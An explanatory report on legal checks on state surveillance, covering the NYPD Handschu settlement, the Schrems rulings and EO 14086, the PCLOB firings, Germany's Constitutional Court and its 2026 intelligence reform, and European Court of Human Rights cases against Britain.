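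The settlement put an independent civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews investigations. But the mayor could abolish the post after five years, according to NYPD's *Current and Proposed Modifications of Handschu Guidelines Required by Settlement* (2016). That August the city's inspector general for the police reported that more than half the investigations it reviewed had continued after their authorisation ran out. In October Haight refused to approve the deal without stronger safeguards.

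The parties rewrote the settlement, and the judge approved the new version in March 2017. The mayor now needs the court's permission to abolish the post of civilian representative. According to Religion Clause's *Revised Settlement Agreement Reached In Suits On NYPD Surveillance of Muslims* (2017), the court can give that permission only after three years without systemic violations. The representative can examine how the police conduct investigations, including their use of informants, and can report to the judge. The system is still operating, and the current representative, who took the post in February 2023, describes it in the *Seventh Annual Report of the Civilian Representative*.

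Haight's involvement did not protect the original limit in an emergency, but it mattered more afterwards. The city had to ask for changes in public, the plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain testimony, and Haight could reject a deal that both sides had signed. Nobody outside the executive branch had a comparable role when Mukasey changed the FBI's rules, which by their own terms create no rights enforceable in court. A newspaper investigation and a sympathetic mayor also contributed to the tightening in New York.

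### The Schrems rulings

EU law gives Europeans a different kind of influence over American executive rules. It generally forbids companies to send personal data to a country unless that country protects the data about as well as the EU does. If the European Commission certifies in an adequacy decision that a country meets this standard, companies can transfer data there freely. In 2000 the Commission certified an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

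In 2013, after Snowden's leaks, Austrian law student Max Schrems complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. The EU Court of Justice annulled the Safe Harbour decision in October 2015. It objected that American security demands overrode the companies' promises, and that Europeans could not go to court to see or correct the data the government held about them. It also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

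The replacement, Privacy Shield, relied partly on President Obama's 2014 directive limiting how the agencies could use foreigners' data. It also offered Europeans an ombudsperson at the State Department. In July 2020 the court annulled Privacy Shield too, in a second case involving Schrems. It found that Section 702 and the executive order on surveillance abroad did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary. Europeans could not enforce Obama's directive in court, and the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the agencies binding orders.

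### Executive Order 14086

In October 2022, President Biden responded with another executive order. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, attributes this choice in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* to American politicians' failure to pass a suitable law. Executive Order 14086 restricts signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, to 12 objectives, such as countering terrorism or espionage. It requires collection to be necessary and proportionate, and it bans surveillance to suppress dissent. It still allows bulk collection for six of those objectives.

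The order also created a way to complain. A journalist in Vienna who suspects that the NSA has read her emails unlawfully can complain to the Austrian data protection authority, which sends her complaint to Washington. A civil liberties officer in the office of the director of national intelligence investigates. If the journalist is dissatisfied, she can apply to the Data Protection Review Court for a review. Three judges from outside the government hear the case in secret, and a lawyer with a security clearance argues her side but cannot tell her what the files contain. The judges can order the agencies to delete her data. Whatever they decide, she receives the same reply, that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy.

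The order gives foreigners more protection than Congress ever has, and it covers surveillance abroad that FISA mostly does not. Foreigners do not vote in American elections, so a bill to protect them would probably have struggled to pass. The agencies rewrote their detailed procedures within nine months. Levi had acted about as quickly in the 1970s, while the bill meant to replace his guidelines failed in Congress.

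But a president can revoke the order with a signature, or add new objectives in secret if he decides that publishing them would endanger national security. The judges sit in a body inside the Justice Department, and only the order and the department's own regulation protect them from dismissal.

The Commission accepted these promises in July 2023 and issued a third adequacy decision, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The decision's conclusions about American surveillance depend on the order. If a president revoked the order, the Commission would have little basis for keeping the decision in force.

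Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, sued to annul the decision, arguing that the review court was not independent and that agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the whole claim on 3 September 2025, according to Wery (2025) in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. It found that the review court's judges were sufficiently protected from dismissal and that bulk collection did not need prior authorisation because the review court could review it afterwards. It assessed the American system as it stood in July 2023, so it did not rule on anything the Trump administration had done since. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy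 Framework*.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The order also relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review the complaints system each year. Congress created the board in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, and made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five members, no more than three from the same party, who serve six-year terms. The board can inspect and report on classified programmes but cannot stop them.

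Vacancies had disabled the board before. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reports that the board was down to one member and had failed to finish a planned public report on surveillance abroad. MeriTalk reported the next year that technology trade groups were pressing the Senate to fill the seats. The Senate confirmed three members in October 2018, shortly before the European Commission's annual review of Privacy Shield.

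In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democratic members of the civil liberties oversight board to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the president fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already about to leave. Beth Williams, a Republican, was then the only member left, and the board could not open new projects, according to the news site The Record.

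LeBlanc and Felten sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour in May 2025. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The statute does not explicitly require the president to have a reason for firing a member, and the government argued that he therefore did not need one. The members replied that Congress had given them fixed terms and deleted an older phrase saying that members served at the president's "pleasure", as MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025) describes.

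The appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that enforces consumer protection law. On 29 June 2026 the justices sided with the president. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. LeBlanc and Felten could therefore be right about the statute and still lose. Their best remaining argument is probably that the board only investigates and advises, so it does not exercise the president's power. The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, which urged the judges to side with them. Even if the judges do, only LeBlanc is likely to return,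 because Walton's order let Felten serve until January 2026 at the latest.

The removals changed the board's advice. In 2023 its three Democrats recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before reading the results of Section 702 searches for Americans, and Williams dissented. In 2026 she publicly urged Congress to renew the power, and the staff published their favourable report on it. Senator Wyden told people not to "fall for it", as quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff's compliance figures may well be accurate. The staff have criticised the government on other subjects, finding that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. But no Democratic member remained to publish a dissent on Section 702.

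### Has pressure from Europe kept the order in force?

President Trump had a motive to revoke Biden's order. *Project 2025*, a policy plan that conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president, had proposed suspending any parts of the order that unduly burdened intelligence collection. Yet the order was still operating in 2026. In July Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's "continuing role" under it. In November a Commerce Department official, Alex Greenstein, defended the framework at a conference in Europe. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, and many would face extra legal work if it collapsed.

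Commercial pressure is the most plausible reason that a Biden order protecting foreigners has survived. It certainly helped bring about the order, which Biden issued to replace a data agreement that the Court of Justice had annulled. But the order may also have survived because it burdens the agencies little, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it restrains them.

The same pressure did not save the oversight board. On the day of the firings, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Record that the board also "allows American companies to move data effectively around the world". The White House went ahead with the firings, and the European Commission left the framework in place. European companies also use American cloud services, so the Commission has its own reasons to keep it.

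*Slaughter* has made that position harder to defend. The FTC enforces the companies' side of the framework, and EU law requires independent supervision. Schrems's group counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and wants the Commission to withdraw the decision. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a review in July 2026, and Schrems was preparing a new lawsuit. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, replied that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The FTC's role is on the commercial side, but the judges who hear complaints about surveillance have weaker protection from removal than FTC members had, because Congress never enacted theirs.

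If the Court of Justice annuls the framework, companies will probably use standard contracts in which the American recipient promises to protect the data. The 2020 ruling also requires them to check that American surveillance law does not prevent the recipient from keeping that promise. They would still need the order for that check, so American businesses would have a reason to defend the order even without the framework.

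## Germany's constitutional protection of communications

In February 1933 a German president suspended a constitutional right with a signature, as easily as an American president can end Executive Order 14086. The drafters of the 1949 West German constitution tried to make such a suspension impossible. Since then, parliament has twice amended the constitution to permit more surveillance, and the Federal Constitutional Court has struck down or narrowed many surveillance laws.

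### The right a president could suspend

Article 117 of the Weimar constitution of 1919 declared the secrecy of letters, telegrams and telephone calls inviolable and allowed exceptions only by national law. But under Article 48, if public order was in serious danger, the president could temporarily suspend seven constitutional rights, including this one, without first asking a court or the parliament (the Reichstag). The Reichstag could only demand afterwards that he withdraw the measure. President Friedrich Ebert used Article 48 more than a hundred times before his death in 1925, so Germans were used to emergency decrees.

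The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights "until further notice" and expressly allowed interference with mail and phone calls beyond the usual legal limits. The police used the decree to arrest thousands of Communists, and an election the following week gave Hitler's coalition a majority, so the Reichstag was not going to object to the decree. In April Hermann Göring set up a wiretapping agency called the Research Office. Nobody repealed Article 117, but the decree that suspended it stayed in force until 1945.

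### What changed in 1949

Article 10 of the new constitution, the Basic Law, protected the same secrets in almost the same words. The main changes were in the provisions around it:

- No office-holder can suspend Article 10. Any interference needs a basis in a statute.
- Anyone who believes that the state has violated their rights can go to court. The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, also hears complaints from individuals and can annul statutes.
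- An amendment needs two-thirds of both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. It must also change the text openly.
- Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects certain basic principles, including human dignity and the rule of law.

Parliament can amend Article 10, because the eternity clause does not list it, but the amended article must still respect human dignity and the other principles the clause lists.

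The right to file a constitutional complaint has been important for challenging secret surveillance. American courts dismissed challenges to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them. Germany's Constitutional Court accepts complaints from people who can show that they are reasonably likely to be affected, which a journalist with sources abroad can often do. Only about 2% of constitutional complaints succeed, but several successful ones have ended major surveillance powers.

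Officials did not always obey Article 10 in its early years. The United States, Britain and France had kept the right to monitor mail and telephones in West Germany to protect their troops. The historian Josef Foschepoth later found government files showing that West German officials had helped the three powers on a large scale, including by opening mail from East Germany. In 1963 the press revealed that the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had been getting Allied agencies to tap phones for it. The interior minister, Hermann Höcherl, replied that his officials could not go around all day with the Basic Law under their arm.

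### The 1968 amendment and the dissent of 1970

The Allies were willing to give up their monitoring rights once West Germany had its own surveillance law. In May 1968 a coalition of the two largest parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), passed a package of emergency laws that included an amendment to Article 10. The amendment allowed a statute to keep surveillance secret from its target and to replace court review with review by a body chosen by parliament, if the surveillance served to protect the democratic order or the security of the state. The G10 Act, passed that August, created a small commission to carry out these reviews.

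The rest of the package reflected lessons from Weimar. It defined several kinds of emergency, including an armed attack on Germany, but allowed no one to suspend Article 10 in any of them. It also protected the Constitutional Court's work, even in wartime.

The state government of Hesse and several lawyers argued that the amendment violated the eternity clause, because a person who never learns of a wiretap cannot go to court over it. In December 1970 the court upheld the amendment. The majority reasoned that the clause stops parliament from abandoning the basic principles it protects, but not from modifying them for good reason. They also reasoned that secret surveillance would violate dignity only if it expressed contempt for the person, and that surveillance to protect the constitution from its enemies did not. But the court required that review by the commission be equivalent to review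 by a court, and that officials inform the target afterwards, once this would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

Three judges dissented, in the court's first published dissent. They included Fabian von Schlabrendorff, who had smuggled a bomb onto Hitler's plane in 1943. They thought the eternity clause prohibited treating people as objects of secret state action without recourse to a judge. They also feared that the majority's reading would let parliament gradually weaken the protected principles. The complainants later lost at the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass v. Germany*.

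The new system left another gap, because the government secretly agreed in 1968 and 1969 to let the three Allies ask the German services for intercepts. Germany cancelled these agreements only in August 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

### The census judgment

Article 10 covers communications in transit, but not records in a government database. The court filled this gap in 1983, after more than a thousand people complained about a national census. The census law let local authorities use people's answers to correct their population registers, so another office could use information against the person who had given it for statistics.

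The court's judgment of December 1983 derived a new right, informational self-determination, from human dignity and the general right to free development of one's personality. This right lets people decide, in principle, who may collect and use their personal data. The judges argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention. For example, a man who expects the state to record his presence at a demonstration may stay at home. The judges also held that automatic processing meant no data was trivial any longer, because a harmless fact becomes revealing when someone combines it with others.

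The state may still restrict the right, but only through a clear statute that serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. Officials may use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, unless another law allows a new use. Independent data protection authorities must check that officials comply. The court accepted nearly all the census questions on these terms, but annulled the rule on correcting the registers.

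The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested this right. Some of the hijackers had studied in Hamburg, and police forces across Germany searched university, population and other records for men who resembled them. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police collected data on about 5.2 million people, but they found no terrorist sleepers. In April 2006, ruling on a Moroccan student's complaint, the court held that such a search required facts pointing to a specific danger, and that the general threat after the attacks was not enough. The court thus upheld the limit, but more than four years after the police had finished searching.

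### Bugging homes

Article 13 of the Basic Law protects the home. In 1998 Helmut Kohl's government and the opposition SPD amended it to let investigators of particularly serious crimes hide microphones in homes, with an order from three judges. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger had resigned as justice minister in 1996 because her own party supported the plan, and she later joined a complaint against the amendment.

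In March 2004 the court upheld the amendment but rejected much of the statute that implemented it. It held that human dignity protects a core of private life that the state may not invade for any purpose, even to solve a murder. For example, officers listening to a couple in their flat may record them discussing a robbery they committed, but if the talk turns to the woman's fear of dying, the officers must stop listening, delete any recording of it and make no use of it. They may not start listening if they have reason to expect such a conversation. The court also limited such surveillance to crimes with a maximum sentence of more than five years.

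Investigators used the power in about 30 cases a year in several of the years before the ruling, and in about ten or fewer a year after it. The drop is good evidence that the limit changed what officials did, although the work of listening live and deleting recordings probably deterred them as much as the principle did.

Two judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, would have annulled the amendment itself. They recalled the 1970 warning about small beginnings and wrote that the task was now to prevent a bitter end.

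### Foreigners abroad

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts international communications, partly by tapping internet exchanges in Germany. For decades the government assumed that the Basic Law did not protect foreigners in other countries. Snowden's leaks led the Bundestag to open an inquiry, which found that the BND had spied on European partners and had searched its intercepts for targets that the NSA supplied. In 2016 the Bundestag explicitly authorized the BND to carry out much of this interception. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists then complained to the Constitutional Court.

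In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Basic Law binds German officials wherever they act. Article 10 protects everyone, so a foreign reporter in Skopje can invoke it against the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. This goes much further than American law, which protects foreigners abroad only through statutes and executive orders.

But the court allowed bulk interception, accepting that a foreign intelligence service needs to look for threats it does not yet know about. It required the legislature to limit the purposes and volume of interception, filter out domestic communications, protect journalists and lawyers, and set conditions for sharing data with other countries. It also required continuous independent oversight, including by a court-like body. The Bundestag responded by creating the Independent Control Council, in which a panel of former federal judges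 and prosecutors approves surveillance in advance.

### Automated police data analysis

Police in Hesse had been using software from the American company Palantir to search many databases at once. A detective who enters a suspect's name can see the suspect's relatives, cars, addresses and phone contacts, and anyone else who appears in the same files, such as a neighbour who once reported a burglary. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

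On 16 February 2023 the court found both laws unconstitutional. The police already held the data lawfully, but the judges ruled that analysing it could be a new and serious intrusion, because software can produce profiles that no officer could assemble by hand. They were particularly concerned about self-learning systems, whose results may be discriminatory or hard to explain.

Under the ruling, the more powerful the analysis a law allows, the stricter the conditions for using it must be. If legislators allow nearly any data and any method, the police may use the analysis only when they have facts indicating a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. If legislators exclude sensitive data and the more powerful methods, they can let the police use it earlier and for less serious threats.

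### The intelligence reform of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag voted 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to rewrite the laws governing the BND and the BfV, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The CDU/CSU and SPD, again in coalition, supported the rewrite, the far-right AfD and the Left Party opposed it, and most Greens abstained.

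The government's main reason was Russia, and it cited plots against German arms executives and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. It also wanted to rely less on allies, whose tips had stopped several terrorist attacks in Germany. Associated Press (2026) noted that German services have long had weaker powers than their main European counterparts, partly because of memories of Nazi and communist repression.

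The explainer in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo BND und Verfassungsschutz künftig hineinschauen dürfen* (2026) lists many new powers for the BfV:

- It can search computers remotely, copy data from devices and intercept encrypted messages.
- It can secretly enter homes, for example to copy data or disable a weapon, with prior approval.
- It can analyse data with AI, and compare images of people with pictures on the internet by their biometric features.
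- It can demand information from payment companies, online platforms and carmakers.
- It can make a telecom company preserve one person's metadata, but may see it only if the suspicion against that person grows.
- It can tamper with explosives, block or redirect data during a cyberattack, and feed false information to the people behind a threat.

The BND may shut down the servers of a foreign state's hackers, and it may enter private homes in Germany. In amendments made days before the vote, the coalition added a prior check on these entries. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, expected the check to have little effect. The amendments also stopped the BfV from accessing all of the federal police's cameras at once, or the face recognition that the police may use on their footage in cases of special danger.

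#### Which rulings it implements

Parliament had to make part of the reform because in October 2024 the court had found fault with the BND's interception of communications between Germany and other countries, and had given it until the end of 2026 to fix the rules. One problem was that the G10 Commission's part-time members did not provide the court-like review the constitution requires. The 1970 majority had let the commission replace the courts on condition that its review was equivalent to theirs.

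In *Stellungnahme zu dem Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Militärischen Sicherheit*, an expert opinion on a separate military intelligence bill, the law professor Bäcker had already called the G10 Act out of date and recommended moving its rules into the services' own statutes. The cabinet's draft gave the commission's work to the Independent Control Council and required the council to approve intrusive measures in advance, according to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*. The draft also let the BND keep the content of bulk-intercepted communications for up to six months and metadata for up to twelve.

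The reform also draws on an April 2022 ruling about Bavaria's domestic intelligence service. The court held that more intrusive measures require stronger reasons for watching a group, so the 2026 bill sorted groups into levels. The civil rights organisation GFF, which has brought many of the recent surveillance cases, argued that the levels in the July draft did not meet the constitutional standard.

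Another part of the 2022 ruling may cause the government more trouble. The court let intelligence services begin surveillance earlier than the police, and on thinner evidence, because they could only gather information and pass it on, not search a home or seize a bomb. The reform now lets the BfV act on what it learns, which weakens the reason for the lower standard. Benamor (2026), in *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, sees this change as a departure from the idea of services that only inform. But Benamor thinks the BND's activities abroad have a different constitutional justification, so the problem is probably more serious for the BfV.

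Sonja Eichwede of the SPD answered in the debate that police and intelligence remain separate, because the BfV may act only where the police cannot. That limit would narrow the overlap between them but would not restore the original arrangement, under which a service that could watch people on thin evidence had no power to act against them.

#### The AI provisions

The 2023 ruling concerned police forces, but its reasoning about combining data applies at least as well to a service that collects information in secret. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, argue that the bill's AI powers do not meet established standards for responsible state decisions. They say the bill uses the urgency of the "Zeitenwende" (turning point), the change in German security policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as a "magic formula" that excuses it from those standards.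 They also object that it binds the BND and the BfV differently, although the BfV needs the stronger control. This objection is reasonable because the BfV mainly watches people inside Germany and can now intervene against them.

Konstantin von Notz, who spoke for the Greens, welcomed the BND's new law but opposed the BfV's, partly because it allows biometric searches of the internet without any meaningful threshold. A threshold matters because an officer may be able to identify a stranger at a demonstration with only a photograph and the pictures that the stranger's friends have posted online.

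#### The next steps

After the Bundestag's vote, a bill goes to the Bundesrat and then to the federal president for signature. The Bundesrat had already asked for changes to the draft, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026). Critics in the legal profession and parliament expect the law to reach the Constitutional Court, where people can file a complaint within a year of the law taking effect.

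Schantz (2026), a lawyer and former senior official, complained in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* that there was far too little time to comment on the 707-page draft law to reform the intelligence services. Leisegang (2026) reports in *Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft* that the federal data protection commissioner and civil society groups considered the draft disproportionate.

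### A line, or a blueprint?

Admirers of the Constitutional Court can point to more than 50 years of rulings that rejected or narrowed surveillance laws. Sceptics reply that legislators learned from each ruling how to write the next law. What happened after five of the rulings partly supports both views. Those five do not include the court's 2010 annulment of Germany's data retention law. The 2008 ruling concerned a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's intelligence service hack into computers.

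| Ruling | What legislators did next | What remained forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1983, census | Passed a new law and held the census in 1987 | Using the answers to correct population registers |
| 2004, bugging homes | Passed new rules in 2005 | Recording the core of private life |
| 2008, hacking computers | Gave the Federal Criminal Police Office this power within the year | Searching a computer without evidence of danger to life, liberty or the state |
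| 2020, foreign interception | Rewrote the BND's law in 2021, and also let it hack foreign telecom companies | Bulk interception without limits on purpose and volume, or without independent review |
| 2023, police data analysis | Hesse rewrote its law within months, and Bavaria authorised similar software in 2024 | Unrestricted analysis without a specific danger |

In every case, the disputed technique returned. The core of private life is the only area in the table that no statute can open to surveillance, and even there officials may listen until they realise what they are hearing. The other limits are conditions that a carefully drafted law can meet. Governments also present new laws as obeying the court. A parliamentary paper from the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) describes the intelligence reform of December 2023 as implementing the court's rulings.

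The blueprint reading still overstates the court's responsibility. Legislators had passed a broader law before each of these rulings, so they did not get the idea of hacking computers or mining police files from the judges. The replacements were usually narrower than the laws they replaced. The 2026 reform fits the blueprint reading even less well. The court had demanded better safeguards for one kind of interception. The coalition met the court's deadline with a bill that also let the BfV enter homes and sabotage weapons, which no ruling had required.

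The court has mostly limited how the state may use a surveillance technique, while legislators have decided which techniques it may use. The small number of bugged homes suggests that these limits do restrain the state, but they take effect slowly, because the court often leaves an unconstitutional law in force for a year or more while parliament replaces it. The BND, for example, kept its old interception powers for 19 months after the 2020 ruling.

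Changes of government have not tested the system much, because the amendments of 1968 and 1998 and the reform of 2026 all passed with votes from both main parties. An AfD government would be a harder test. The BfV shares files with its state counterparts, and Leisegang and Biselli describe widespread concern that the AfD could soon govern Saxony-Anhalt and gain access to those files. Christian Wirth, an AfD member, complained that the reform lets the BfV cut a state's service off from the shared information, and called it a "Lex AfD", a law aimed at one party. But a future federal government that included the AfD would control the BfV and have that same power.

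In December 2024 the main parties wrote the Constitutional Court's basic structure and its judges' 12-year terms into the Basic Law to protect them from a hostile majority. Previously, an ordinary majority could have changed both. Amending the Basic Law requires a two-thirds majority, which is 420 of the Bundestag's 630 votes, and the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens together have 413. If the court annuls parts of the 2026 reform, the coalition therefore cannot simply amend the Basic Law as its predecessors did in 1968 and 1998.

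A quarter of the Bundestag, or 158 members, can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law directly. Among the opposition parties, the Greens and the Left Party have 149 members between them, and the AfD has 150. Unless one of those two parties applies jointly with the AfD, or a state government brings a case, the challenge will have to come from individuals.

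## The European Convention on Human Rights in Britain and Russia

Five German lawyers lost their challenge to the G10 Act in the Constitutional Court in 1970, then complained under the European Convention on Human Rights. European governments signed this treaty in 1950, and it now binds 46 states. Its court sits in Strasbourg. When Britain has lost surveillance cases there, it has usually passed a statute that set clearer rules but kept the surveillance power. Russia lost a case in 2015, kept its interception system, and left the Convention in 2022.

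### How the Convention limits surveillance

Article 8 gives everyone a right to "respect for his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several purposes, including national security and the prevention of crime.

If the police tap a trade union official's phone, the government must, under the legality test, point to a law that permits the tap. The public must be able to read that law, so an internal police manual would fail. The law must also be precise enough to show when officials may use the power. Under the necessity test, the tap must go no further than its purpose requires and come with safeguards against abuse. A government that fails only the legality test can often fix the problem by writing its existing practice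 into a statute.

The official can complain to the court in Strasbourg once she has tried the national courts. Governments could originally refuse complaints from individuals, but Britain accepted them in 1966 and every member state has had to since 1998. The court can declare a violation and award compensation, but unlike Germany's Constitutional Court, it cannot annul a statute. The Committee of Ministers, on which every member government has a seat, checks whether the losing state has complied. Its strongest sanction is expulsion.

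Article 15 lets a government derogate from some rights, including Article 8, during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must notify the Council of Europe, which oversees the Convention, and go only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The court can review whether it went further than that. Britain derogated during the conflict in Northern Ireland and again after 11 September 2001, both times to detain terrorism suspects. It had less need to derogate for surveillance, because Article 8 already has an exception for national security.

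### Klass v. Germany

In *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the German government told the European Court of Human Rights that it had never monitored any of the five lawyers who brought the case. Like Germany's Constitutional Court, the European court let them challenge the surveillance law itself without proof of a wiretap. It reasoned that requiring such proof would make Article 8 meaningless. Later complaints about secret surveillance have relied on this part of the ruling.

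The judges then ruled unanimously against the five. They wrote that powers of secret surveillance characterise "the police state" and are tolerable only where strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions. They also accepted that Europe faced sophisticated espionage and terrorism, which made some secret surveillance necessary. The case therefore depended on whether the G10 Act had adequate safeguards. Under the act, officials needed facts pointing to a serious crime and had to show that other methods would fail or be much harder. An order lasted three months at most, and the G10 Commission could stop it. The judges thought it desirable in principle for a judge to supervise surveillance, but found the commission independent enough.

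Two parts of the reasoning look weaker now. The court approved the act partly because it did not allow "exploratory or general surveillance", a condition that later judges gave up. The court also assumed that German officials obeyed the law, since it had no evidence otherwise, which is a weak reason when the surveillance is secret.

### Malone and the 1985 act

Britain had no wiretapping statute when James Malone, an antique dealer, stood trial in 1978 for handling stolen goods. The prosecution admitted that the police had intercepted one of his calls. Malone sued, and the judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against him. Megarry reasoned, much as Taft had in *Olmstead*, that the Post Office had tapped the line on its own premises without trespassing. The tapping was legal "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". But Megarry compared English law unfavourably with the German safeguards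 in *Klass* and urged Parliament to legislate. The government refused in April 1980. The home secretary said that a statute would let the courts inquire into interceptions, which would limit their use.

Telephone tapping was fairly restrained in practice. Since 1937 the police had needed a warrant signed by a minister, normally the home secretary. Home secretaries granted a little over 400 telephone warrants a year in England and Wales in the 1970s. The number in force at the end of the year rose from 237 in 1958 to 308 in 1978, while the number of telephones more than tripled. A senior judge who examined a sample of cases found them in order. But these were administrative rules, and ministers had twice widened the definition of serious crime without asking Parliament.

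In August 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Malone. It found British law so obscure that nobody could tell which parts of the practice bound the government and which parts the government could change at will. The judges also found a violation in the way the Post Office gave the police lists of numbers a suspect had dialled. Five years earlier, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court had refused to protect the same kind of information.

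In October 1984, Home Secretary Leon Brittan stressed that the court had acknowledged the detailed procedures already in place, according to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament's debates. The Interception of Communications Act 1985 largely put those procedures into law without reducing surveillance. It made unauthorised interception a crime and created a tribunal for complaints, but ministers still approved the warrants. The act also let them authorise intercepting international traffic without naming a target. The tribunal never upheld a complaint in its 15 years.

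### The gaps that Parliament filled in 2000

Britain's Interception of Communications Act 1985 covered public telephone networks but not private ones. Merseyside Police monitored the office phone of Alison Halford, one of its own assistant chief constables, while she was suing over sex discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour in 1997 because no law regulated taps on an employer's internal system. In May 2000 it ruled against Britain again, over a microphone that the police had attached to a house in 1993 under Home Office guidelines rather than a law.

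Parliament passed the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act that July. The act set statutory rules for surveillance that officials had been conducting without them, covering private networks, informants and undercover officers. It also created the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can hear claims against the intelligence agencies. The act gave investigators a new power to demand encryption keys and set rules under which many public bodies could obtain metadata.

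The timing owed much to the Human Rights Act 1998, which took effect in October 2000. The Act lets British courts apply the Convention directly, so officials who carried out surveillance without a statutory basis would soon have started losing cases there. Judges can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, but only Parliament can change the statute.

The European Court of Human Rights' rulings on bulk interception came much later. In 2008, eight years after Parliament had replaced the 1985 act's rules on international communications, the court held that those rules had been too vague.

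### From emergency retention to the Investigatory Powers Act

In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive behind Britain's data retention rules. The government introduced the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill on 14 July, with the support of all three main party leaders. The House of Commons dealt with it in a single day, and it became law on 17 July. The act let ministers order companies to store metadata for up to 12 months and extended interception warrants to companies abroad. Ministers said that criminal investigations would otherwise lose evidence, but the bill was urgent because of the court's ruling against retention.

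The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 had a sunset clause and expired at the end of 2016. Ten days earlier, the EU court had ruled against it in *Tele2 and Watson*. By then Parliament had passed the broader Investigatory Powers Act.

The 2016 act also legalised the bulk collection of phone metadata, which GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, had carried out since 1998 under a vaguely worded clause of a 1984 telecommunications law. The government did not admit this until November 2015. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled the next year that the collection had violated Article 8 until ministers disclosed it. The 2016 act gave the intelligence agencies explicit powers to collect metadata, intercept communications and hack equipment in bulk. It also let ministers make companies store a record of the internet services each customer uses.

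In return, ministers lost sole control over warrants. Under the "double lock", a minister issues an interception warrant and a judicial commissioner, who has been a senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. This was a bigger constraint than anything in the 1985 or 2000 acts. But it applied to a larger set of openly acknowledged powers, and nothing suggests that the agencies collected less.

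### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

After Snowden's leaks, civil liberties groups and journalists complained to the European Court of Human Rights about GCHQ's bulk interception under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. GCHQ tapped undersea cables, discarded some of the traffic, and searched the rest for selectors, such as a suspect's email address. Analysts then chose which results to read.

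On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber of 17 judges unanimously found that this had violated Article 8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *UK surveillance regime* (2021). It found three main defects. A minister had approved the warrants, with nobody independent involved. Warrant applications did not describe the types of selector that GCHQ would use. And analysts could use selectors linked to a named person without first getting internal approval. Voorhoof (2021) notes that the system also violated journalists' right to protect their sources. By 12 votes to five, the judges accepted the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies such as the NSA.

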